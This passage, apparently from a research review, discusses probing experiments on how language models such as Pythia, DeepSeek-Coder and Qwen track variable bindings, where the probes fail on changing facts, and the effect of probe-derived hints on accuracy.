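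*Legible Failures* also includes one code-specialised model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. It answered 27.3% of the list questions correctly, compared with 23.0% for Pythia 6.9B and 57.1% for the general Qwen2.5 7B. Heavy training on code clearly didn't make the task easy, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training because the models come from different families. The probe was right for only 21.3% of the questions. Yet when Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's answer into the prompt before the question, DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%. A gain that large should require a much better probe, and the individual results that might explain it no longer exist.

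### When the binding changes

The checkpoint results so far concern facts that do not change after the list states them. The same probing method did much worse when facts could change. On the boxes task, probes recovered a box's initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its current contents with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

This agrees with the experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which pretrained models kept the original bindings and collected the operations only when asked.

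Ravulapalli and colleagues also found problems with a simpler kind of change, in which a later instruction replaced one of the tasks in a list. When Pythia 1.4B answered wrongly, the probe identified the current task 30.7% of the time, close to the baseline, although it did well on plain lists. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones didn't help. Accuracy was 22.1% with the rule and 24.9% without it.

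Despite its failure on boxes, the method can sometimes find a value that a program has changed, as it did in the six models that followed a variable through Python programs. When those models answered wrongly, the probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline, and it did not simply pick the most recent value. However, the right value was often the model's second-ranked answer.

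The results were less clear on programs from existing collections of coding problems. The researchers wrote the probe's value into the prompt as a hint and compared its effect with that of a wrong hint. Wrong hints had lowered accuracy in all 18 runs on the lists, as expected if the hint's content matters. On these programs, however, wrong hints also corrected some errors in every model. For DeepSeek's model, the probe's hints corrected 49% of errors and wrong hints corrected 33%, so much of the improvement may have come from having any hint at all.

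The rise during Pythia's pretraining is thus evidence about how models learn to bind, but not about how they learn to track changes. Probing for the Python variables at the same checkpoints would come closer to testing the latter. The programs would have to be simple enough for the smaller models to get some of them right. Otherwise, if a probe failed at 410M, it would again be hard to tell whether the probe was at fault or the task was beyond the model.
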